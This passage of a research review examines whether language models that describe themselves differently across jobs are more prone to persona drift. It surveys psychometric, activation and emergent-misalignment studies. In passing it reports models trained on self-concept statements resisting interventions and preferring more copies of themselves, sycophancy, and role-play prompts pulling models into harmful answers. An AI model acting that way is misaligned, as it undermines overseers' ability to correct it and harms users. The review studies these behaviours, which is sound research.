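|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 | .60 | .40 | .25 |
| B | .60 | .60 | .40 | .00 |
| C | .95 | .60 | .40 | .37 |

All three models have the same raw score. B's profiles agree no better within a role than between roles, so its score reflects only inconsistent answers. C answers consistently within each role and describes itself differently in the two.

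Averaging several runs has much the same effect as the correction. If the developer averages ten runs in each role, the reliability of A's profiles rises to about .98, and its uncorrected score falls from .40 to about .27. Most studies of people collect only one set of ratings per role, which rules out both methods. A model's corrected score is therefore not comparable with the uncorrected scores in those studies.

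Repeated runs within a role need to include every kind of noise that affects comparisons between roles. Setting a model's temperature to 0 nearly eliminates random word choice, because the model then picks the most likely word each time. Its answers to identical questions would hardly change, so its reliability would look almost perfect and the formula would correct almost nothing. But its answers might still depend on the order of the questions. If the model answered them in one order as a tutor and in another as a coder, researchers would mistake the effect of the order for a difference between roles.

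*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) uses a cruder measure of noise, the share of questions on which three versions of a prompt don't all produce the same answer. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts a one-point shift the same as a complete reversal.

### Biases that repetition doesn't remove

Repeating a question averages out random errors, but not a bias that affects every answer in the same way.

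The order of the answer options is one source of bias. For *LMLPA* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to what extent it produced text that people could see as disrespectful or dismissive. It answered that it never did when the options were in the usual order, and that it "always" tried to be respectful when the order was reversed. The two answers mean the same, but scoring the keywords alone would have put them at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers could notice the error and correct the score because the model had written full sentences. Many studies accept only a number, which is easier to process but would hide such an error.

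Models may also agree with statements regardless of their content. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites several studies that found this tendency. An assistant that has it strongly might agree both that it is organized and that it is disorganized. If it agrees more readily as a companion than as a code reviewer, its cross-role standard deviation will rise, even if the correlations between roles stay the same.

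Models' flattering answers about themselves are more likely to hide differentiation than to create it. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta skewed their answers to a 100-item Big Five questionnaire towards what people consider desirable. An assistant that rates itself near the maximum on every virtue in every role will have highly correlated profiles, even if it behaves very differently in those roles. The same problem affects Donahue's index in people. Including pairs of traits that are about equally desirable, such as "cautious" and "bold", would make real differences easier to detect.

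Language models learn some self-descriptions almost word for word in training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the phrase "as an AI language model" through the training of OLMo 2, a small open model. The phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in a close substitute for the general text the model first learned from, and about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues that then taught it to behave as an assistant.

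The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When Šekrst demanded a one-word answer without hedging, the denials fell to 15, and nine answers claimed consciousness. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with river walks and birdsong. Removing the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, changed its self-descriptions more than any rewording did, and most of the trained self-description disappeared. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Commercial assistants are far larger and go through much more training of this kind.

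These trained phrases could make a model appear to differ between roles when it doesn't. In a coding task, the model might say that it has no feelings and rate itself 1 for "anxious", while in a late-night chat it might not. Asking about conduct rather than feelings should reduce this problem.

### Answers to the same questionnaire

Language models can score very consistently when they repeat exactly the same questionnaire. Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits that models are known for, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their scores for traits such as verbosity and deference were stable across runs, with correlations of at least .965.

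Changing the type of question had a much larger effect. Contreras measured the same tendencies, such as caution, with direct statements and with multiple-choice scenarios, and the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders (average r = −.07). A differentiation study that used only one format could therefore produce a precise score that another format wouldn't reproduce.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of question order and wording, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They tested about 25 open models on two questionnaires, one for the Big Five and one for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders, and the researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most tests they set the temperature to 0 so that the variation came from these changes rather than from random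 word choice.

Larger models answered more consistently, but even the answers of models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, which Tosato and colleagues regard as serious instability. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. If its typical answers to different questions vary with a standard deviation of one point, this much noise would lower the correlation between two runs in the same role to about .92. The model would then get a raw differentiation score of .08 even if its typical answers were the same in every role. This is small enough to correct for, though answers to a few questions may vary much more than the average suggests.

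The larger models may also be less steady than they appear. They rated themselves higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may vary less simply because they are extreme.

Some obvious remedies made the ratings less consistent. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering gave more varied ratings, apparently because they found different justifications each time. Letting models see their earlier answers made the largest ones steadier but the smaller ones much less steady. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues tested seven models in *CAPE* and found that including earlier conversation made answers more consistent. That isn't necessarily a sign of a stable self-description, because a model that has just called itself organized can copy that answer unless the next question is asked in a new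 conversation.

Prama and colleagues also reported that open models gave noisier and more contradictory self-ratings than commercial ones. But each model rated each pair of opposites only once, so some of the contradictions could be due to chance.

Older results were also mixed. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) covered 18 models and found reliable personality scores only for some of them and under particular prompts. Larger models trained to follow instructions did better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a study of 18 models in which eight did well, and adds that the researchers created a "sample" by putting random descriptions of people into the prompts. This could have made the scores look more reliable, since a model told to be a shy librarian in one prompt and a party host in another will give scores that differ by much more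 than the noise. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concluded that models' scores vary much more than people's when they take the same test repeatedly.

### Models that play characters

Language models change their self-ratings to match a character described in the prompt. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that such prompts moved self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour. Tosato and colleagues had models answer as an ordinary assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk and two characters based on psychiatric diagnoses. Models reported more of the desirable traits as the teacher than as the assistant, and fewer as either clinical character. These changes in self-description are large, but they reflect what the researchers wrote in the prompts.

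Although nobody scripted how stable the answers would be, the monk's varied less than the assistant's when the question order changed, and those of the character with schizophrenia varied more. A model playing someone with disorganized thinking may give inconsistent answers because it is playing the part well, which complicates Tosato and colleagues' suggestion that inconsistency could be a warning sign of a badly behaved model.

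Other played characters have given quite repeatable answers:

- *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times as each of a set of survey respondents. Any two answers to the same question were identical about 70 per cent of the time, and 82.5 per cent of the variation in answers reflected differences between characters rather than between runs.
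- In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models filled in a symptom questionnaire as particular patients, 50 times each. For five of the six models, the standard deviation of the scores averaged only 2 to 4 per cent of their mean. When the researchers removed the patient descriptions, different models gave scores that ranged over nearly the whole scale.
- In *Stable Personas* (2026), the average self-rating of a played character moved by at most 0.20 points between the sixth and the eighteenth turn of a conversation.

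A detailed character sheet probably makes a model's self-descriptions more consistent by supplying the answers. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that their self-reports agreed better across separate conversations when the prompt included a persona. An assistant without such a description has to infer how talkative or cautious it is, so we can't judge its consistency from that of a model playing a character.

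An earlier study, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), looked at personal values instead of traits. Models played fictional characters and real people in conversations on different topics, then filled in a questionnaire about values. The researchers checked whether the characters who scored highest on a value after one conversation also scored highest after another. Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 models kept this ranking more consistently than Llama 2 and Phi models, but none was as stable as people. All of these models are now several generations old.

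### The assistant in different settings

Few studies come close to measuring how an assistant sees itself in its own jobs. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a 60-point Big Five questionnaire under neutral conditions and then in six places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. The neutral scores hardly varied over five repetitions, so sizeable changes from them are unlikely to be random noise.

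Gemini 2.0 Flash rated itself up to 10 points higher on Openness and Extraversion in some places, and Claude Sonnet 4's ratings rose by more than 7 points in the bar. GPT-4o-mini changed less, with its Conscientiousness score typically falling by about 2 points in homes and restaurants. But when the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, that score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The software and instructions around a model can evidently affect its self-description more than the situation does.

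Yu and colleagues conclude that models on their own change less than people do. That comparison is hard to interpret because their table lists changes of less than 0.1 for models whose scores, according to the text, moved by several points. The study also uses situations from human life, such as getting divorced or sitting in a bar. A chatbot can't do either, so a prompt saying that it has is more like assigning it a character than a job.

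Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) used more realistic roles in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.2 took part in conversations as a chat partner, or as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged its personality from what it had said. Even when the prompt mentioned no traits, GPT-5.2 came across as more open when chatting and more conscientious when buying or selling. The students in Sheldon and colleagues' study similarly described themselves as most conscientious at work and least conscientious among friends.

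Role accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in Openness, while an explicit instruction to be open accounted for 25 per cent. For Neuroticism, the corresponding instruction accounted for 93 per cent. The effect of a role therefore depends heavily on the trait, and a single differentiation score for all five traits would hide this. A second model's judgments agreed reasonably well with Gemini's, but Nagao and colleagues didn't check either against human judges. They also didn't ask GPT-5.2 to rate itself, so their results show how it came across, not how it would describe itself.

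Differences between roles also show up inside models. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had two small open models answer the same questions in six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. They recorded how each role prompt changed the model's internal activity and repeated this 30 times for each role. Every time, the pattern was closer to others from the same role than to those from any other role, even for the lawyer and the professor. A differentiation study needs this kind of comparison, but with self-ratings instead of internal activity. Another limitation is that the prompts spelled out how each occupation thinks.

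None of these studies has the default assistant rate itself separately after tutoring, coding and keeping someone company, with enough runs in each role to average out the noise. Such a test would also need care, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that models that had merely evaluated a policy, such as one favouring caution, tended to shift their self-reports or behaviour towards it without being asked to adopt it. An assistant might call itself patient for the same reason after discussing patience with a teacher for an hour.

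The models that rated themselves in these studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but their developers have since released newer ones. The evidence on question order and paraphrasing comes mainly from older open models. Tosato and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only to test the effect of reasoning before answering.

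## Does a varied self-description make a model more likely to drift?

No one has shown that it does. The worry comes from applying the fragmentation view to language models, and the argument has three premises:

1. A model that describes itself differently across roles has no single internal representation of its own character.
2. A model's descriptions of itself match how it behaves.
3. A character that isn't shared across roles is easier to displace, under pressure or in a long conversation.

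If all three claims are true, a fragmented self-description is a warning sign of persona drift. The weakest claim is that self-descriptions match behaviour. The other two are harder to judge because researchers have studied models playing assigned characters much more than the ordinary assistant doing different jobs.

### Is there one character behind the descriptions?

One character can describe itself differently in different roles. Judith, the barrister who is timid with her parents, describes herself in two ways because she accurately sees how she changes. A model with a single representation of the assistant could also describe itself differently when tutoring and when coding, using some knowledge of what each job requires.

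*The Assistant Axis* looked for such a representation inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. The researchers collected up to 1,200 answers in each of 275 roles, from tutor and reviewer to ghost and pirate, and averaged the activations for each role. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. They then used principal component analysis, the method behind Donahue's index, to find the main ways the roles differed.

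In all three models, the largest component of difference separated fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, from roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default assistant was 3 per cent of the range from the consultant end of this component and nearer the middle on the others.

Many of an assistant's ordinary jobs are close to its default persona. When the researchers told the models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the job but still said they were language models. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end changed this, and Qwen, told to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The results are more consistent with a shared core that the model adjusts to each job than with a separate character for each job.

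The core may not contain much, though. Even answers with little in common can be averaged, so an average of 1,200 answers doesn't show that the assistant has a detailed and settled character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that the assistant is a fictional character that developers never defined fully or coherently, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, the model might fill them differently when tutoring than when coding, and its self-descriptions would differ for the reason the fragmentation view suggests.

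Researchers could check this with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the technique represents a trait as a direction in the model's activations, calculated as the difference between the average activations for two contrasting groups of responses. If an assistant's activations showed the same level of honesty in every job but different levels of playfulness, its core character would look more unified than its questionnaire answers suggested.

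### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

According to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), psychologists trust personality questionnaires for two reasons that may not apply to models. First, people know themselves fairly well and want their answers to match their behavior. Second, people's scores predict what happens to them. Big Five scores, for instance, help to predict divorce and success at work.

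*The Personality Illusion* compared 12 models' self-ratings with their choices in tasks adapted from psychology. One task tested sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing view. Another tested risk-taking with a game in which the model chose how many cards to turn over and bad cards cost points. Only about 24 per cent of the links between self-rated traits and task choices were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction expected from research on people, about what guessing would produce.

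*The Personality Illusion* found that telling models to be agreeable changed their self-ratings but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Self-ratings matched behaviour more closely in some larger models. In Qwen3 235B, 82 per cent of the links between the two ran in the expected direction, but it was the only model to do reliably better than chance.

Broad traits poorly predict particular actions in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked models about the behaviour to be tested, such as how carefully the models intended to turn over cards in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated .40 on average with behaviour in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. This is about as high as the correlation between people's intentions and actions. The Big Five ratings predicted almost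 nothing.

But the models could still see their earlier answers when they did the task, and may have acted to match them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for honesty, which the researchers measured by how models reported their confidence in their answers, fell only from .67 to .53. Across all the tasks, just two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link.

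The sycophancy results give particular reason to doubt that a questionnaire can predict drift. Models' self-reports agreed fairly well between the two kinds of session (.59), but their behaviour did not agree at all (−.02). A developer who looked only at the self-reports would have thought the models much steadier than they were.

Self-reports can also correlate negatively with the behavior they describe. In a test of implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers (r = −.59), and this pattern persisted in separate conversations.

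Contreras asked models about their own habits and found that only self-reported verbosity matched behaviour, so the use of questionnaires borrowed from human psychology doesn't fully explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but .18 with human ratings of the same text. Contreras warns that researchers who rely on models as judges could overestimate how accurate self-reports are.

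*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios around statements from questionnaires. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. Some of the mismatches may have been sensible, since a model might generally recommend considering the other person's perspective but advise against it when that person wants to do something harmful.

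Training a model to hold a particular view of itself can nonetheless change what it does. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on statements about what the models are. This changed which interventions the models resisted and whether they preferred to have more copies of themselves, even in scenarios the training had never mentioned. But a differentiation score is calculated from a model's ratings of itself on a list of adjectives, and the evidence that those ratings reflect its conduct is weak.

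### What makes a model drift?

Early research on drift mostly had models talk to one another. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024) compared drift across nine models, using conversations in which pairs of models discussed 36 personal themes, such as their lives and feelings. Li and colleagues found in the same year that models could depart noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they proposed that the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows.

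Subject matter also affects drift. *The Assistant Axis* tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where a reply fell along the assistant axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

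In these conversations, drift was more a reaction to what the user had just written than a gradual loss of character. A loosely held character might still be easier to displace, since the same message could move one model further than another. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that training moves models towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers them" to it.

When Qwen's first reply was further from the assistant end, its second was more likely to be harmful, with correlations between .39 and .52. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Keeping activations within the assistant's usual range cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to exploit role-play, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

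These results show that holding a model near its default persona helps, but not that models which describe themselves differently across jobs are harder to hold there. The researchers didn't measure differentiation, and three models would be too few to reveal a pattern anyway.

### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. The researchers copied each conversation at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but answer "Python" after hours of coding. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless text of the same length and asked again.

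One comparison of 23 models used a single long session. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant, and 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Across the wider set of sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. The models' manner and willingness to state preferences shifted, but their answers about their identity hardly changed.

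This can be consistent with the finding that models stay in character while coding, since a model can remain an assistant throughout and still become chattier. *The Assistant Axis* measured activations during the work, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Claude had also written the assistant's side of the session that all 23 models continued, so models from other developers may have picked up Claude's manner from the text.

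The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. In a check, judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the average change, and their pooled estimate was about 1 per cent of the scale. In results added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most (1.20 points), GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The spread among these recent models suggests that drift does not necessarily disappear as models become more capable, although these scores may also depend on the judge.

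The test also consists mostly of self-descriptions, which is a larger problem for this question. If a model says it has no preferences in a new chat but says it likes Python after coding, it has described itself differently in two settings, and Ding and colleagues count that difference as drift. Differentiation and their drift score would therefore be correlated partly by definition.

Ding and colleagues also avoid this by measuring whether models obeyed an instruction to output one command and nothing else. After the long session, four Anthropic models often broke this rule. Most models from other developers followed it, though several wrote much longer answers than before. A study of differentiation would need outcomes like these, which depend on what a model does rather than how it describes itself.

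### Less stable personas after harmful training

The closest thing to support for the fragmentation view comes from models damaged by further training. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on insecure code and, for comparison, copies of the same models on secure code. Each version then answered 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question.

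After training on insecure code, the differences between characters' mean answers grew by 70 per cent on average. Repeatability for the same character fell by 75 per cent, which corresponds to roughly four times as much spread in repeated answers. Much of this loss came from extra training of any kind, since repeatability also fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code. But the models trained on insecure code were more likely to change an answer by two points or more. None of the four models became detectably worse at a general knowledge test, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the results.

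Costa and Vicente also trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, with good medical advice as a control. The more misaligned a model became, the more its answers differed between characters (r = .90 and .96). These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only four datasets.

Baird's objection to the human studies applies here too. After training on the insecure code, GPT-4o's share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent. If one character's answer moves from 4 to 5 and another's from 1 to 0, the gap between them grows, though their opinions may differ no more than before. Costa and Vicente recognize that extreme answers can increase the differences between characters. They also found that the activations for different characters varied in fewer ways in the final layers of one model, so the change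 isn't only in answering style. But this suggests that the characters became less distinct in some respects, even as their ratings moved further apart.

Costa and Vicente measured differences between personas after harmful training, so their study doesn't test whether such differences are a warning sign of misalignment. The personas were also characters the models were told to play, and the bad behaviour came from new training rather than from drift during use.

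### Does training a character make it hold?

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of the training that developers use to shape an assistant's character. They used three small models and 11 personas, ranging from loving to sarcastic to malicious. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and trained the model to prefer answers that fitted them. The model then produced 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which the researchers also used to train it.

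To test whether the personas were stable, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to being a generic assistant. The trained models stayed in character more reliably than these and, on average, more reliably than models whose activations the researchers had steered towards a persona.

In a second test, the original model gave the first reply, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The first reply was an example of ordinary assistant behaviour, which could pull the trained model out of character. A classifier was then used to identify the persona from the second reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its scores for the three models were .79, .66 and .84 after the first stage of training, and .95, .86 and .95 when the models had also trained on their own reflections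 and conversations.

So learning to describe a character may help a model keep to it. But the second stage also gave the models more training, which could account for the improvement regardless of what the extra examples contained. Two replies are also a short test compared with hours of coding. Maiya and colleagues didn't compare a character who is the same in every job with one who adapts, so their results can't show whether a uniform self-description works better. They also didn't train any model with more than 10 billion parameters.

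### Different manners and the same values

A model can change its manner without changing its values. In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a user asks several versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids, and all of them decline to help the user buy them illegally. The sarcastic version jokes that the user must want to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches, and the casual one replies that it is "not really comfortable" helping.

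These are separately trained copies, so they show only that manner and values can vary independently, not that they do when one assistant changes roles. But a questionnaire made up of words such as "playful", "formal" and "gentle" would give an assistant a high differentiation score if its manner changed between roles, even if it refused the same requests in all of them. A developer would learn more by scoring manner and values separately, because an assistant that is less playful with a grieving user is probably doing its job well, while one that is less honest with him is a reason for concern.

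A model can also describe itself consistently and still drift. In *Stable Personas*, seven models played people with different levels of ADHD, a disorder that affects attention and impulse control, in 18-turn conversations. Their self-ratings hardly changed. But when three of the models rated the conversations for symptoms, they found that the characters faded. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, these ratings fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale for characters with strong symptoms and by 2.4 points for those with moderate ones. The three models had agreed closely with five psychologists in a separate check on 20 written accounts of a working day.

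The fall may have occurred partly because the other speaker asked only simple, neutral questions, which gave the characters little reason to be impulsive. Even so, the self-ratings in *Stable Personas* did not show the fall at all.

This study also raises a problem for the idea that a firm character protects against drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites research in which models gradually stopped following a user's instructions and returned to their default responses. If that is what happened to the ADHD characters, a strongly held default persona would have made them fade faster. The same persona might make it hard to turn an honest assistant into a flatterer, but also hard for the model to keep playing a villain through a long conversation. Researchers would have to decide which persona they want the model to keep before they could say whether a uniform self-description helps.

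### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The human studies are about distress, which has no established counterpart in models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* notes that researchers still dispute whether models have any form of experience. A model's answers to a depression questionnaire wouldn't settle that dispute, because its other self-reports match its behaviour poorly.

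Drift is also different from poor adjustment. Ruth could be miserable for years while staying quiet in every meeting and talkative with every friend, and Daniel could change from month to month and enjoy himself. So we can't use the correlations of about .3 between differentiation and depression to estimate how strongly differentiation would be related to drift in models, or even in which direction.

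The nearest human equivalent of drift is a change within the same role. In both groups English and Chen studied, people who changed more within a role also felt less authentic. This finding concerns how people felt, but it is a reason to check first whether a model describes itself consistently within each job. An assistant that is always blunt when reviewing code and always gentle when tutoring may be easier to rely on than one that is moderately polite in both but varies from one conversation to the next.

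### A test that would decide

Researchers could test the warning sign by measuring self-descriptions first and drift later. They would ask many models, or copies saved at different stages of training, to rate themselves after tutoring, coding and other ordinary jobs. Each would get a differentiation score corrected for noise and a separate score for how stable its self-ratings were within each job. They would then put the same models through long conversations, including emotional and philosophical ones, and check whether their behaviour changed. For example, human raters who didn't know the differentiation scores could judge whether a model's advice had become more flattering than its advice on the same problem in a fresh conversation.

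Studies of this question need to control for the average level of each trait and for capability. A model that rates itself very favourably will look undifferentiated, and it might also resist drift for unrelated reasons. Larger models answer questionnaires more consistently and may also be better at following their original instructions in a long conversation, so researchers who don't measure capability could mistake its effect for that of a unified character.

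The study would need many models. With 23, the number that Ding and colleagues compared, researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about .55 or more. Detecting a correlation of .30, similar to those in the human studies, would take about 85 models. Models from the same developer share much of their training, and successive versions of one model share even more, so 85 related models would provide less information than 85 unrelated ones.

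If the fragmentation view is right, more differentiated models should drift more than other models that are equally capable, rate themselves equally favourably and are equally stable within each job. If the specialization view is right, differentiation should not affect drift once those things are taken into account. Or unstable answers within a job might predict drift while differences between jobs don't. This seems the most likely result, because both instability and drift involve a model changing when its job has not.

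Finding that models with more varied self-descriptions drift more wouldn't prove that the variation causes the drift. Some models may be unusually sensitive to text they have just read, which would make them describe themselves differently after each job and also change more when a user pressed them. A developer could then use varied self-descriptions as a warning sign, but training the model to give the same description everywhere would hide the sign without making the model steadier.

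To separate these possibilities, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same values, with the same amount of text. One copy would learn to describe itself as having the same manner in every job, and the other as adapting its manner to each job. If the adaptable copy drifted more in later conversations, that would be good evidence for the fragmentation view. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, but for models, the methods of Maiya and colleagues already provide most of what researchers would need.

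I know of no published study of either kind, though one may exist. Costa and Vicente come closest because they measured both differences between personas and consistency within them, and controlled for capability. They would still need to test the ordinary assistant in its own jobs, measure it before any drift occurs, and adjust for how much of the rating scale each model uses.
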